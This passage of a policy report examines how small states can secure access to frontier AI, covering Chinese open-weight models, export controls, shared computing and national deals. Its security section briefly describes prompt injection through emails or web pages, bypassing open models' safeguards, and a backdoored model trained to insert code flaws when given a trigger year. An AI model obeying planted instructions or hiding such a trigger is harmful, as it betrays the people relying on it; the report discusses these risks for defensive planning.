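A developer could also stop publishing weights, and it has an obvious reason to do so if it can charge for its best model. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later, but it has no obligation to keep that interval short. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

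The Chinese government might also restrict access. In July 2026 officials reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, described both Washington and Beijing as tightening their control. Chinese companies have kept publishing weights since then. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could change course, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

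On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and that they warned removing the models later would take years.

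Their recommendations are not law and concern the United States. Still, an Estonian firm hoping to work on an American defence contract might have to keep Kimi out of its software. A small state could also come under pressure over a Chinese model in its power grid, as Micronesia did over a Chinese bid for its undersea cable. Ergo would avoid that problem, but using it would put the state another 84 days behind by Raschka's measure.

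The United States could also try to slow Chinese developers. American companies and agencies accuse them of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, better defences against it would leave small states with fewer good open models. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) points out that Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened those defences. This is some evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend mainly on distillation, but it comes from only one model, and Moonshot may have collected the answers before the defences were strengthened.

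Cyberattacks may change the politics of open weights more than trade rivalry does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an Epoch test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. In October a wave of serious software flaws led Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to write in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. If supporters are having doubts, governments may find it easier to restrict the next release.

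Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for Kimi K3. If developers reduce these abilities further, a small state's defenders will get weaker tools along with everyone else.

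### Security and censorship

A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China. That answers one of the main objections to Chinese chatbots, as long as the government's engineers control what the machines can connect to on the internet.

Outsiders can still manipulate a model that a country runs at home. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents using leading American models. Newer models may be more resistant. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this kind of hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The risk is lower for an office that only translates documents than for one whose agent can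 send email or make payments.

Open-weight models have weaker safeguards against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also had little difficulty bypassing the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested. This matters mostly to the people whom criminals attack. A ministry that uses the model may even benefit, since fewer refusals make defensive work easier.

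The hardest risk to rule out is a hidden trap, where a model has been trained to cause harm only under certain conditions. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could build such a trap, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has. A small state could not easily find one by inspecting the trillions of numbers in a model's weights. It can limit the damage by having people or other software check the model's code, and by not giving the model control over anything critical.

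The evidence of censorship is firmer. CAISI's 2025 tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in that result, but Chinese law does require chatbots to follow the official line on many subjects. Such censorship could be a serious problem for a school or a foreign ministry, but it would rarely come up in a tax office.

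Weights at least give the user a way to correct the problem. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A small state could use a version like that, or test a model on sensitive questions in its own language before offering it to the public. It couldn't retrain a closed model this way without the provider's help.

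### The encryption controls of the 1990s

People who think governments can't contain open-weight models often point to encryption. For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its sale abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software. Industry also pressed for change, and the government had removed most of the controls by 2000.

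For several years, American companies could generally export encryption software easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days. People abroad could get much stronger protection from PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Its supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally take out of the country, and scanned it in Europe.

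Kimi K3.1 Pro gives this argument some support. In June 2026, the US government kept two models from foreigners, including Mythos 5. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's attack tests. The June order could not have stopped this release because Moonshot, the model's developer, was outside its reach.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips that a government can refuse to license. A few skilled programmers could write good encryption software from published mathematics, but only a handful of companies can train a model near the frontier. Governments know where to find those companies, so they may be able to stop future models even if they can't recall existing ones. A stored model also falls further behind with every new release, whereas a 1997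 copy of PGP could still protect a letter well years later.

The encryption controls also did harm while they were failing. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys but offered most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Many banks and shops abroad used the weaker version because it was all they could legally get. The same could happen with AI. If someone leaked the weights of a restricted American model, a criminal in Estonia could use them, but an Estonian hospital could not lawfully use them or ask the developer for support.

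## Can small states get better access by acting together?

The Kimi K3 cluster would cost Nauru about $130 per person a year if it paid alone. If all the Pacific island states except Papua New Guinea split the cost, each person's share would fall to about 60 cents a year, because these states have about 2.7 million people between them.

Small states can act together by sharing computers, buying AI services as one larger customer, or negotiating with a producer state as a bloc. These approaches protect against different threats.

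| | Helps with | Does little about | Likely time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying together | High prices, short notice, neglect of small markets | Government orders | One to three years |
| Sharing computers | Withdrawal of a service run from abroad | Chip controls, broken cables | Three years or more |
| Negotiating as a bloc | Government orders, lists of approved users | High costs of serving a market | Months for a narrow request, years for a full agreement |

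The times are rough estimates. EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputer programme, was founded in 2018 and took about three years to open its first machines to users.

### Buying medicines and vaccines

Six independent states and three British territories in the eastern Caribbean, with fewer than 700,000 people in total, have bought medicines together since the 1980s. An agency of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States invites drug companies to bid for the whole group's order, and members commit to buying the chosen products through the agency. The region's shared central bank holds money for the payments, so suppliers don't have to worry about whether each government will pay on time. When the agency compared prices for 20 common drugs in 2001–2002, it found that its prices were on average 37 percent lower than what countries paid individually.

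A similar pool could probably save money on open-weight models, because several hosting companies can run the same model and bid against each other, just as several factories can make the same generic drug. If nine governments each spent $300,000 a year, a 37 percent saving would total about $1 million a year. A closed frontier model is more like a patented drug, because only its developer and approved resellers can sell it. The nine governments' combined order of $2.7 million would hardly matter to a provider with $50 billion in revenue.

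The main AI companies already serve nearly all small states, so a joint contract may improve the terms more than basic access. The group could ask for a year's notice before a company raises prices or retires a model. Its members could also share the work of testing a replacement, which would be fairly easy in the eastern Caribbean because all nine governments work in English. European universities already buy cloud services in a similar way through GÉANT, the organisation that links their networks. It runs joint tenders for institutions in about 40 countries, so a university in Malta doesn't have to negotiate with Microsoft alone.

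Joint buying worked much less well for Covid-19 vaccines while they were in short supply. COVAX, a programme that international health organisations set up in 2020, pooled demand from rich and poor countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered just over 900 million. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and got many of the early doses. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. India held back vaccine exports in March 2021 because infections were soaring at home, and the institute's deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

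Small states still benefited from COVAX. Tonga received 24,000 vaccine doses through it in March 2021, enough to give two doses to about 12 percent of its people. Tonga would probably have struggled to get a manufacturer's attention on its own.

A purchasing pool for AI would have the same weakness as COVAX if it bought only from American companies. A single US export order could cut off every member at once, and the companies would probably serve American customers first if computing power ran short. To reduce these risks, the pool would need a supplier outside the United States, or model weights that it had already downloaded and could run.

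### Europe's shared supercomputers

EuroHPC is the strongest existing example of shared computing. The EU and national governments buy supercomputers together, and researchers, companies and public authorities apply for time on them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a January slide deck, lists eight working systems with about 30,000 GPUs. Four are in small states (Finland, Slovenia, Bulgaria and Luxembourg). The eight systems cost €510 million to buy, of which the EU paid €240 million, and had given computing time to more than 2,300 projects. By November a newer German machine, JUPITER, was among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

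The programme is now adding "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with engineers, data and training for organisations that want to develop AI. Six of the 19 factories are in small states. Countries without a factory can have an "antenna", a national office that helps local users reach a machine elsewhere. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists 13 countries with antennas, 11 of them small states, including Iceland, Malta and Moldova. Estonia has neither, but helped pay for LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland.

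EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) says the factories and antennas have "mobilised" €2.6 billion, a figure that may include money not yet spent. In January, ten of the 19 factories, including those in Austria and Lithuania, still had no machine. Malta is creating a €10 million antenna, according to MaltaToday's *Malta chosen to host one of Europe’s AI factories*. AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025) reports that the antenna will connect Maltese users to a Greek AI factory. Engineers were still installing that factory's supercomputer in January. Latvia's antenna has a partner in Finland, where the LUMI supercomputer is already running.

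Having access does not mean that a country will use it. Figures that EuroHPC JU presented in about 2024 show how many projects researchers in each country had proposed and won:

| Country | Proposed | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 92 | 73 |
| Denmark | 13 | 12 |
| Cyprus | 9 | 5 |
| Estonia | 2 | 0 |
| Slovenia | 2 | 0 |
| Iceland | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 1 |

Denmark and Cyprus won more projects per inhabitant than Italy, so the programme does not seem to shut out small members. Estonia, Slovenia and Iceland submitted only five proposals between them. Their researchers may have used national machines or their country's share of a joint one, which these figures probably leave out. Still, some small states seem to need people who can write and run projects more than they need a larger quota, and the antennas may help with that.

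EuroHPC is also a poor emergency replacement for a commercial API. A team that wants to test its software can get access about two weeks after a monthly deadline. The standard large allocation has two deadlines a year and a four-month review, so a team that just misses a deadline could wait ten months. Start-ups and other companies have faster routes. A Maltese company could use EuroHPC computing time to adapt an open-weight model to Maltese, but a hospital that lost its API could not expect a working substitute within a few days.

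In a shortage, countries that own part of a supercomputer would have an advantage. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that the EU's share of the computing time is open to users from every member state and from associated countries. The host country and its partners control the rest. If American models went offline across Europe, Finland could reserve some of its share of LUMI for Finnish ministries, while users in countries without a stake competed for the EU's share. EuroHPC's rules allow special access in emergencies, but its members might not agree that losing access to an AI model was an emergency. Applications for computing time will also come from more countries, since Canada plans to join EuroHPC (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

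All the GPUs on EuroHPC's January list come from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. Using both protects the programme if one runs short of chips, but an American export order could cover both. Existing machines would keep running, so Europe would have time to respond. A Pacific centre with 64 chips from one company would be in a similar position, but it would have little to offer the United States in return for new chips. If the centre were in Fiji, Tonga would also lose access whenever the cable between them broke.

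### Declarations and the AI Playbook for Small States

Other regions have produced mostly plans. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and 54 states endorsed an African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025. Both prioritize computing infrastructure. Another initiative, launched during South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025, is meant to bring in money and technical help. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council estimates that building capacity this way could take five to ten years.

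The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and its leaders backed a regional AI safety network in 2025. UNESCO published an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean in 2021. Pacific ministers agreed on closer digital cooperation in their Lagatoi Declaration of 2023. None of these initiatives provides a shared AI computer or a joint contract with a model provider. Even a funded project can be slow to start, as the Pacific banking project was.

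The eastern Caribbean may be better prepared to act together than its lack of AI projects suggests. Besides the medicines agency and the central bank, five of its states share a telecoms regulator. They could add AI services to an institution that already runs tenders or writes technical rules, which would be quicker than creating a new one.

In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* at the United Nations, allAfrica reported. The playbook collects practices from members of the Forum of Small States' digital network. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States* lists the problems that prompted the playbook, including a lack of money and skilled people, and domestic markets too small for economies of scale.

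The playbook can save an official in Samoa from writing an AI policy from scratch. Yew and colleagues see it as reflecting the idea that small states gain sovereignty through coalitions that pool demand and talent. That is a sensible aim, but the playbook pools only advice, so it would have made no difference to access in June 2026.

### Building a frontier model together

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies train their own frontier model together. The partners would be countries that have talent, data and computers but can't keep up with the leaders alone. The economic case is that they can share the cost of training the model, and then each country can run it at home (inference) as much as it needs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal,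 compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies.

The cost of writing it is rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs in billions of US dollars, by extending past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computer cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures leave out most of the staff and the many experiments that come before a successful training run, so they are not yearly budgets. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take up to $300 billion of that, and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on keeping the support of voters and local communities, for example through electricity subsidies. He admits that his numbers could be far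 off, but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

If the EU, Canada and Australia paid in proportion to their economic output, the project would cost each country roughly 0.5 percent of that output a year for four years. Estonia's share would be about $225 million a year, or $165 per person. That is about a hundred times the per-person cost of the Kimi K3 cluster for a country of one million people.

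Small states would have little say in how the project was run. Leicht proposes a core coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. He suggests looser cooperation with Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one tier below the members', but they would not get full voting rights, because he thinks too many votes would slow decisions. Abecassis and colleagues also want managers to be free from day-to-day political control, and suggest that licensing rights could depend on each member's contribution.

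Who holds the model's weights may matter more to a small member than who votes. The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. If Estonia had its own copy, it could keep using the model after a quarrel with the other members, but if the consortium ran the model in France, Estonia would still depend on a foreign service. Giving every member a copy would cost almost nothing, though it would give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

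The project would still depend on American suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues assume continued access to advanced chips, many of them from US companies. Leicht expects Washington to try to block sales once the project looks likely to succeed. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold machines and materials that American chip companies need, such as chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML. He also expects the United States to offer individual members better deals to leave, so members would have to commit money they could not withdraw.

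Public money has come slowly so far. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but the EU didn't open bidding until July 2026, for up to seven sites. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the EU hopes for over €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment. Only about €1 billion had been committed at that point, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, and the chips will be American. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 in total, while Woodward and Rogoyski put a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 550,000.

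Leicht doubts that governments will ever pay for his plan. He also rejects a cheaper project that would stay a few months behind the best models. He argues that a weaker model would not be enough if Washington withheld the best ones, and would be unnecessary if it didn't, because countries could import them. His argument overlooks short interruptions like the one in June, when most customers managed with a slightly older model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sets a more modest goal for mid-sized powers: enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. It thinks their best opportunity is in AI for industry, where Europe, Japan and South Korea already have strong companies.

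Europe has built an alternative to an American system before. The US military controls GPS and can deny its signals to others. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 2002 EU governments approved their own system, Galileo, over American objections. Its first services began in December 2016. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and public spending had passed €10 billion by 2020.

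Small EU members benefited from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. A phone in Malta receives the same free signal as one in Germany, and Malta paid only through its normal contribution to the EU budget. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most phones could still navigate because they also used GPS. But a satellite can serve any number of phones at no extra cost, whereas every answer from an AI model uses computing power. Navigation satellites also last ten years or more, while a shared AI project would have to replace its model every few months, so members would have to keep agreeing on new spending.

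### Negotiating as a bloc

Abdillahi thinks African governments should negotiate together now, because data centres take years to build and the United States is already deciding who gets access. She argues that countries seeking separate deals with Washington or an AI company negotiate from weakness, accept poor terms, and prevent a common African position from forming. She wants African governments to have a formal part in talks about restoring access after a suspension, and sees the African Continental Free Trade Area as the best existing framework for a common position.

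More than 20 African states have fewer than 10 million people, and they have the most to gain from acting together. The Gambia can't offer an AI company a large market, but Africa as a whole has about 1.5 billion people and many of the minerals that electronics companies need.

The main objection, which Abdillahi acknowledges, is that blocs act slowly. African governments began negotiating the free trade area in 2015, signed the agreement in 2018 and started trading under it in 2021. The June suspension lasted 18 days. A bloc that began negotiating a common position on the first day would almost certainly have been too late, so it would have to agree beforehand on what to ask for and who would speak for it.

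Even a rich and well-organised bloc has limited power in a crisis. The EU has about 450 million people and a Commission that can negotiate trade for all of them, yet it won no early exemption for its members in June. Its earlier success in loosening American controls on encryption took years. Abdillahi notes that African states benefited from that change only after EU members did, and had no part in shaping it.

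A producer state can also treat members of a bloc differently. The AI Diffusion Rule favoured ten EU countries over the other 17, which gave the ten less reason to fight it. The chip rule of November 2026 covers four ASEAN members, and Singapore is seeking better terms for its own companies. That is reasonable, since Singapore can't be sure its neighbours will enforce the rules as strictly. But if it gets an exemption, the other three will lose their most useful ally in the negotiations.

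Members of a joint buying group may also be tempted to make separate deals. Suppose six governments together spend $10 million a year, and the largest accounts for half of it. If a provider offers that government 20 percent off to sign separately, it saves $1 million a year and leaves the other five with half the bargaining power. The eastern Caribbean medicines pool reduces this risk because its members are all small and have committed to buying through the agency. A Pacific AI pool that included Papua New Guinea, with more than 10 million people, would have to give that country a good reason to stay.

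Small states outside a major bloc also risk being left out of the talks altogether. G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. None of the seven is a small state. Estonia is represented through the EU, which attends G7 summits, but Tonga has no similar representation.

A bloc could move faster if it made a smaller request that didn't require its members to agree first on minerals, trade or China. The Pacific Islands Forum or the African Union, for example, could ask Washington for a named contact and for warning before an order takes effect, given at the same time as to other partners. Even two days' warning would have let African ministries switch to another model before Monday morning, though a government worried about a dangerous model might refuse to wait.

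## Do national deals with AI companies and local hosting secure supply?

Small states can also negotiate with AI companies on their own, and by late 2026 several had done so, mostly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of these deals are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which record what both sides intend to do but usually can't be enforced in court.

OpenAI makes national deals through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 projects under it in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six dealt only with education.

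| Country and companies | What they supply | For how long | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia: OpenAI, Google | ChatGPT and Gemini for upper secondary schools | Since autumn 2025 | Part of a €6 million programme in 2026 |
| Malta: OpenAI, Microsoft | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft Copilot for people who finish a course | One year each | None |
| Iceland: Anthropic, Google | Claude for about 260 teachers, Gemini for about 300 | Six months, to April 2026 | None |
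| Iceland: OpenAI | A restricted cybersecurity model for two agencies | Since November 2026 | None |
| Rwanda: Anthropic | Claude for government programmers and 2,000 educators | Three years | None |
| Singapore: OpenAI | A lab with more than 200 jobs, plus training | "Next few years" for the jobs | OpenAI commits over S$300 million |
| Singapore: Anthropic | Technical exchanges on testing models and handling incidents | Not announced | None |

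Rwanda, with about 14 million people, is too large to count as a small state, but its deal is the only one here announced to last more than a year.

Luxembourg agreed a partnership with the French company Mistral in 2025. A letter from the US Commerce Department would not stop Mistral's models as directly as it stopped Anthropic's, although Mistral trains and runs its models on American chips. The tradeoff is that Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones.

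### What the countries got

Estonia negotiated the strictest data terms. OpenAI and Google may not train their models on what students write, and must store it in agreed data centres, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. The ministry also negotiated with Mistral but found that its product wasn't ready, and said it was open to talks with any European company whose model met the ministry's criteria. By March 2026, 71 percent of teachers had activated the ChatGPT and Gemini accounts they were offered, Apolitical reports. If one company withdrew, many teachers would already have an account with the other, though a single US government order could apply to both companies.

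The price also looks good. The programme was planned to cover 58,000 students and 5,000 teachers by September 2026, according to *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, from Estonia's Ministry of Education and Research. Fintech Baltic's *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the 2026 budget at €6 million, half of it paid by the state. The whole budget comes to about €95 per person for training and software, compared with about $240 a year for an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription.

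Malta's deal covers far more people, but their free access is temporary. OpenAI (2026) announced that anyone who completes a course from the University of Malta gets ChatGPT Plus free for a year. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* points out that neither the Maltese minister nor OpenAI's representative addressed who would pay for a second year. If 100,000 people finished the course, renewing their subscriptions at the list price would cost the government $24 million a year.

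Emerging Europe also criticises Malta for not hedging between suppliers. That is a little unfair, because residents can choose Microsoft Copilot instead (heise online, *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*). But Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft is a weak second supplier.

*Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, from the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, describes Iceland's work with Anthropic as a voluntary experiment with about 7 percent of the country's primary and secondary teachers. Iceland designed it to inform a later decision about whether to use AI tools in education at all. This is a more limited project than Anthropic suggested when it presented the work as one of the world's first national AI education pilots.

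In Rwanda, Anthropic is providing API credits, training and subscriptions. Some of the access lasts for less than the three years of the MOU. For example, graduates of an earlier pilot were to get one year of Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

The announcements of the Malta and Rwanda deals, and of Singapore's MOU with OpenAI, contain no promise to keep services running if the US government restricts them. The signed texts may contain one, but a minister who had won such a promise would probably have mentioned it. Even if they do, none of these deals could have preserved access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

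California is a much bigger buyer, but its deal for Claude brought no more security. *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (Constantin, 2026) reported the deal on 29 June, when Fable 5 was still offline for Californians as for everyone else. A free or heavily discounted service can even leave a government worse protected, because providers often cap compensation at the fees a customer has paid.

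### Three products sold as "sovereign"

Cloud companies also sell "sovereign" services, which promise a country more control than an ordinary cloud does. The survey by Meinhardt and colleagues, for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sorts these services into three tiers. The institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the survey is fairly critical of all four, finding that their products often change how a country depends on them without ending that dependence.

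The simplest product is local data storage with extra technical controls. The American company still owns and runs the cloud, but keeps the customer's data inside an agreed territory. Microsoft also lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, so they can make their stored data unreadable to Microsoft by revoking a key. This helps protect against spying, but it doesn't keep the service running, because Microsoft can still switch off the machines. Estonia's clause about data centres has the same limit.

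In a locally operated cloud, a domestic company uses American technology but runs the machines and controls access to them. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software, and two other French firms run Bleu on Microsoft's. Google could not simply lock out S3NS's customers remotely, but it could stop supplying updates, and the service would gradually become insecure.

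Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud also has separate machines and staff who live in the EU. But Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues think it offers less legal protection than a cloud with a local owner.

The strongest form of local hosting is a disconnected cloud, which runs in the customer's own building or a secure site without a link to the supplier's global network. In Luxembourg, the local company Clarence sells one built on Google's technology. Without that link, nobody abroad can send it a shutdown command. The supplier can still withhold repairs, new versions and perhaps software licence renewals, and Meinhardt and colleagues question how disconnected some of these systems really are. Before buying, a government should ask how long the system would run without further contact from the supplier, and then test the answer.

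None of the three necessarily includes a frontier model. Google offers versions of Gemini for disconnected machines, but a government that buys a cloud service without a model still has to find one to run on it.

### Why a server at home may not help

Suppose an American company runs its best model for the Estonian government in a data centre in Tallinn. The data stay in Estonia, and an Estonian subsidiary employs all the engineers. The US Commerce Department then sends the parent company a letter like the one Anthropic received. The parent controls the subsidiary, and the parent's managers in the United States face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking export law, so they would almost certainly tell the subsidiary to shut the model down.

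Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council points out that American export controls apply to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. The June order would have been especially awkward for a locally operated cloud, because the company would have needed a licence even to let the Estonian engineers work on the model.

Local hosting does solve other problems, since a local server keeps working when an undersea cable breaks and can shorten delays and satisfy data-protection laws. Abdillahi therefore includes local hosting among her partial remedies and suggests that African governments could require it of AI companies that want to serve banks and other regulated industries.

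She also warns that such a rule makes a market harder to enter, which is a serious risk for a small market. At the prices assumed earlier for Kimi K3, a cluster of 64 chips costs nearly $1 million a year in machines and power. A company that earns $1.2 million a year in a country would spend most of that on complying, and might leave.

### Promises to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to use every legal means available to contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. Amazon has made a similar promise to fight suspension orders. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies' technical controls don't remove American jurisdiction.

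Microsoft has fought its own government before over data in a small state, but its victory lasted only until Congress changed the law. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. The company refused to hand them over and won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which made clear that such warrants cover data abroad, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

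Delay helped the customer in that case because the emails stayed in Ireland during the lawsuit. But when a government orders a service suspended, the customer normally has no access while the case is heard unless a judge blocks the order at once. Judges are often reluctant to do that when the government cites national security.

Microsoft's promise remains untested, because no publicly known order has yet tried to stop its cloud across Europe. The nearest cases are not very encouraging. Microsoft didn't go to court for the sanctioned prosecutor of the International Criminal Court when he lost his email. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, though he said it had not happened.

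The June 2026 suspension didn't test Microsoft's promise to defend its cloud services either, because the order went to Anthropic. Microsoft resells Anthropic's models, but its cloud kept running without them. The promise may not cover the loss of a single model, and copies of Microsoft's code in Switzerland wouldn't include another company's weights.

Microsoft's promise to Europe still has some value for Estonia or Malta, because an official who expects a lawsuit may write a narrower order. It doesn't cover Singapore or Tonga.

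### What a small state can offer

Chatham House, a London think tank, advises countries to trade their strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models, and to specify in any agreement when the other side may suspend it. The advice is aimed at mid-sized powers. Few small states have anything as hard to replace as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, but they do have some things that AI companies want.

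In 2023, about 40 Icelandic volunteers helped OpenAI train GPT-4 to write better Icelandic, a partnership that Meinhardt and colleagues describe as a trade of good data for access. Iceland could make this trade only once with the same data, because it can't take back what a model has already learned. A language test that experts keep up to date is better to trade, because a company needs it again for every new model. The Institute of the Estonian Language now compares how well models handle Estonian language and culture. But Estonian has only about a million speakers, so it matters more to OpenAI's reputation than to its sales.

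Small countries also make good test markets, because a company can reach a whole school system through one ministry. Researchers from Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying more than 9,000 Estonian students who use the school version of ChatGPT. Malta gave OpenAI the chance to announce the first country to offer ChatGPT to everyone, and the next country to do so will probably get less in return.

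Cheap energy seems more valuable, since electricity is a large cost of running a data centre. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, citing industrial power prices more than four times American ones. But Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI also distanced itself from a large project in Norway, which has plenty of hydropower. Even a finished data centre mostly serves foreign customers. The host country should reserve part of the centre's computing power in the original contract, while the company still needs permits and a grid connection.

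Singapore has the strongest bargaining position, with rich customers, skilled engineers and a convenient location. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information says that OpenAI's lab there will be the company's first outside the United States. Anthropic followed in October with an office and an MOU on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to request access to models but has struggled to get it. She also stresses that American export controls didn't restrict Singapore. Five weeks later the new chip rule did, despite the two MOUs and S$300 million of investment.

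Alliances may matter more than assets for getting access to restricted models. According to *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026), Iceland announced on 4 November that its cyber-response team and government IT centre had received a specialised OpenAI model through a screening programme. Iceland has about 400,000 people and no army, but it belongs to NATO. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the company already supplies NATO's own institutions and supports allied governments. Iceland's membership probably helped it get access more than any payment could have, and Nauru does not have that route.

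A small state should ask for things the company can deliver. OpenAI can promise a year's notice before a price rise, a full copy of the customer's data in a standard format, and help with a fallback, but it can't promise to disobey an American order. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models as well as closed ones, so a government could require its supplier to make each public service work with an open-weight model too.

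### Getting locked in

A successful deal makes it harder for a country to switch suppliers. Chatham House warns that lock-in can build up unnoticed as a country's software, data formats and staff training all come to fit one supplier. Suppose a government has built 12 public services on one company's models, and an engineer needs six weeks to move and retest each one. Two engineers would need 36 weeks to move them all, and the supplier would know this when negotiating the contract's renewal.

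The University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education* page lists a one-year contract with OpenAI, ending on 5 December 2026. A short contract lets the university leave sooner, but it also lets OpenAI change the price sooner, and by the time it ends the staff will have a year of habits and saved work in ChatGPT.

Hardware can also tie a state to one foreign supplier. Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres that it can sometimes deliver within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found finished or planned ones in 25 countries, including Armenia, which has about three million people. A small state with few engineers can get a working system quickly by buying one. But moving to chips from AMD or Intel later could mean rewriting a lot of code, and those companies are American too.

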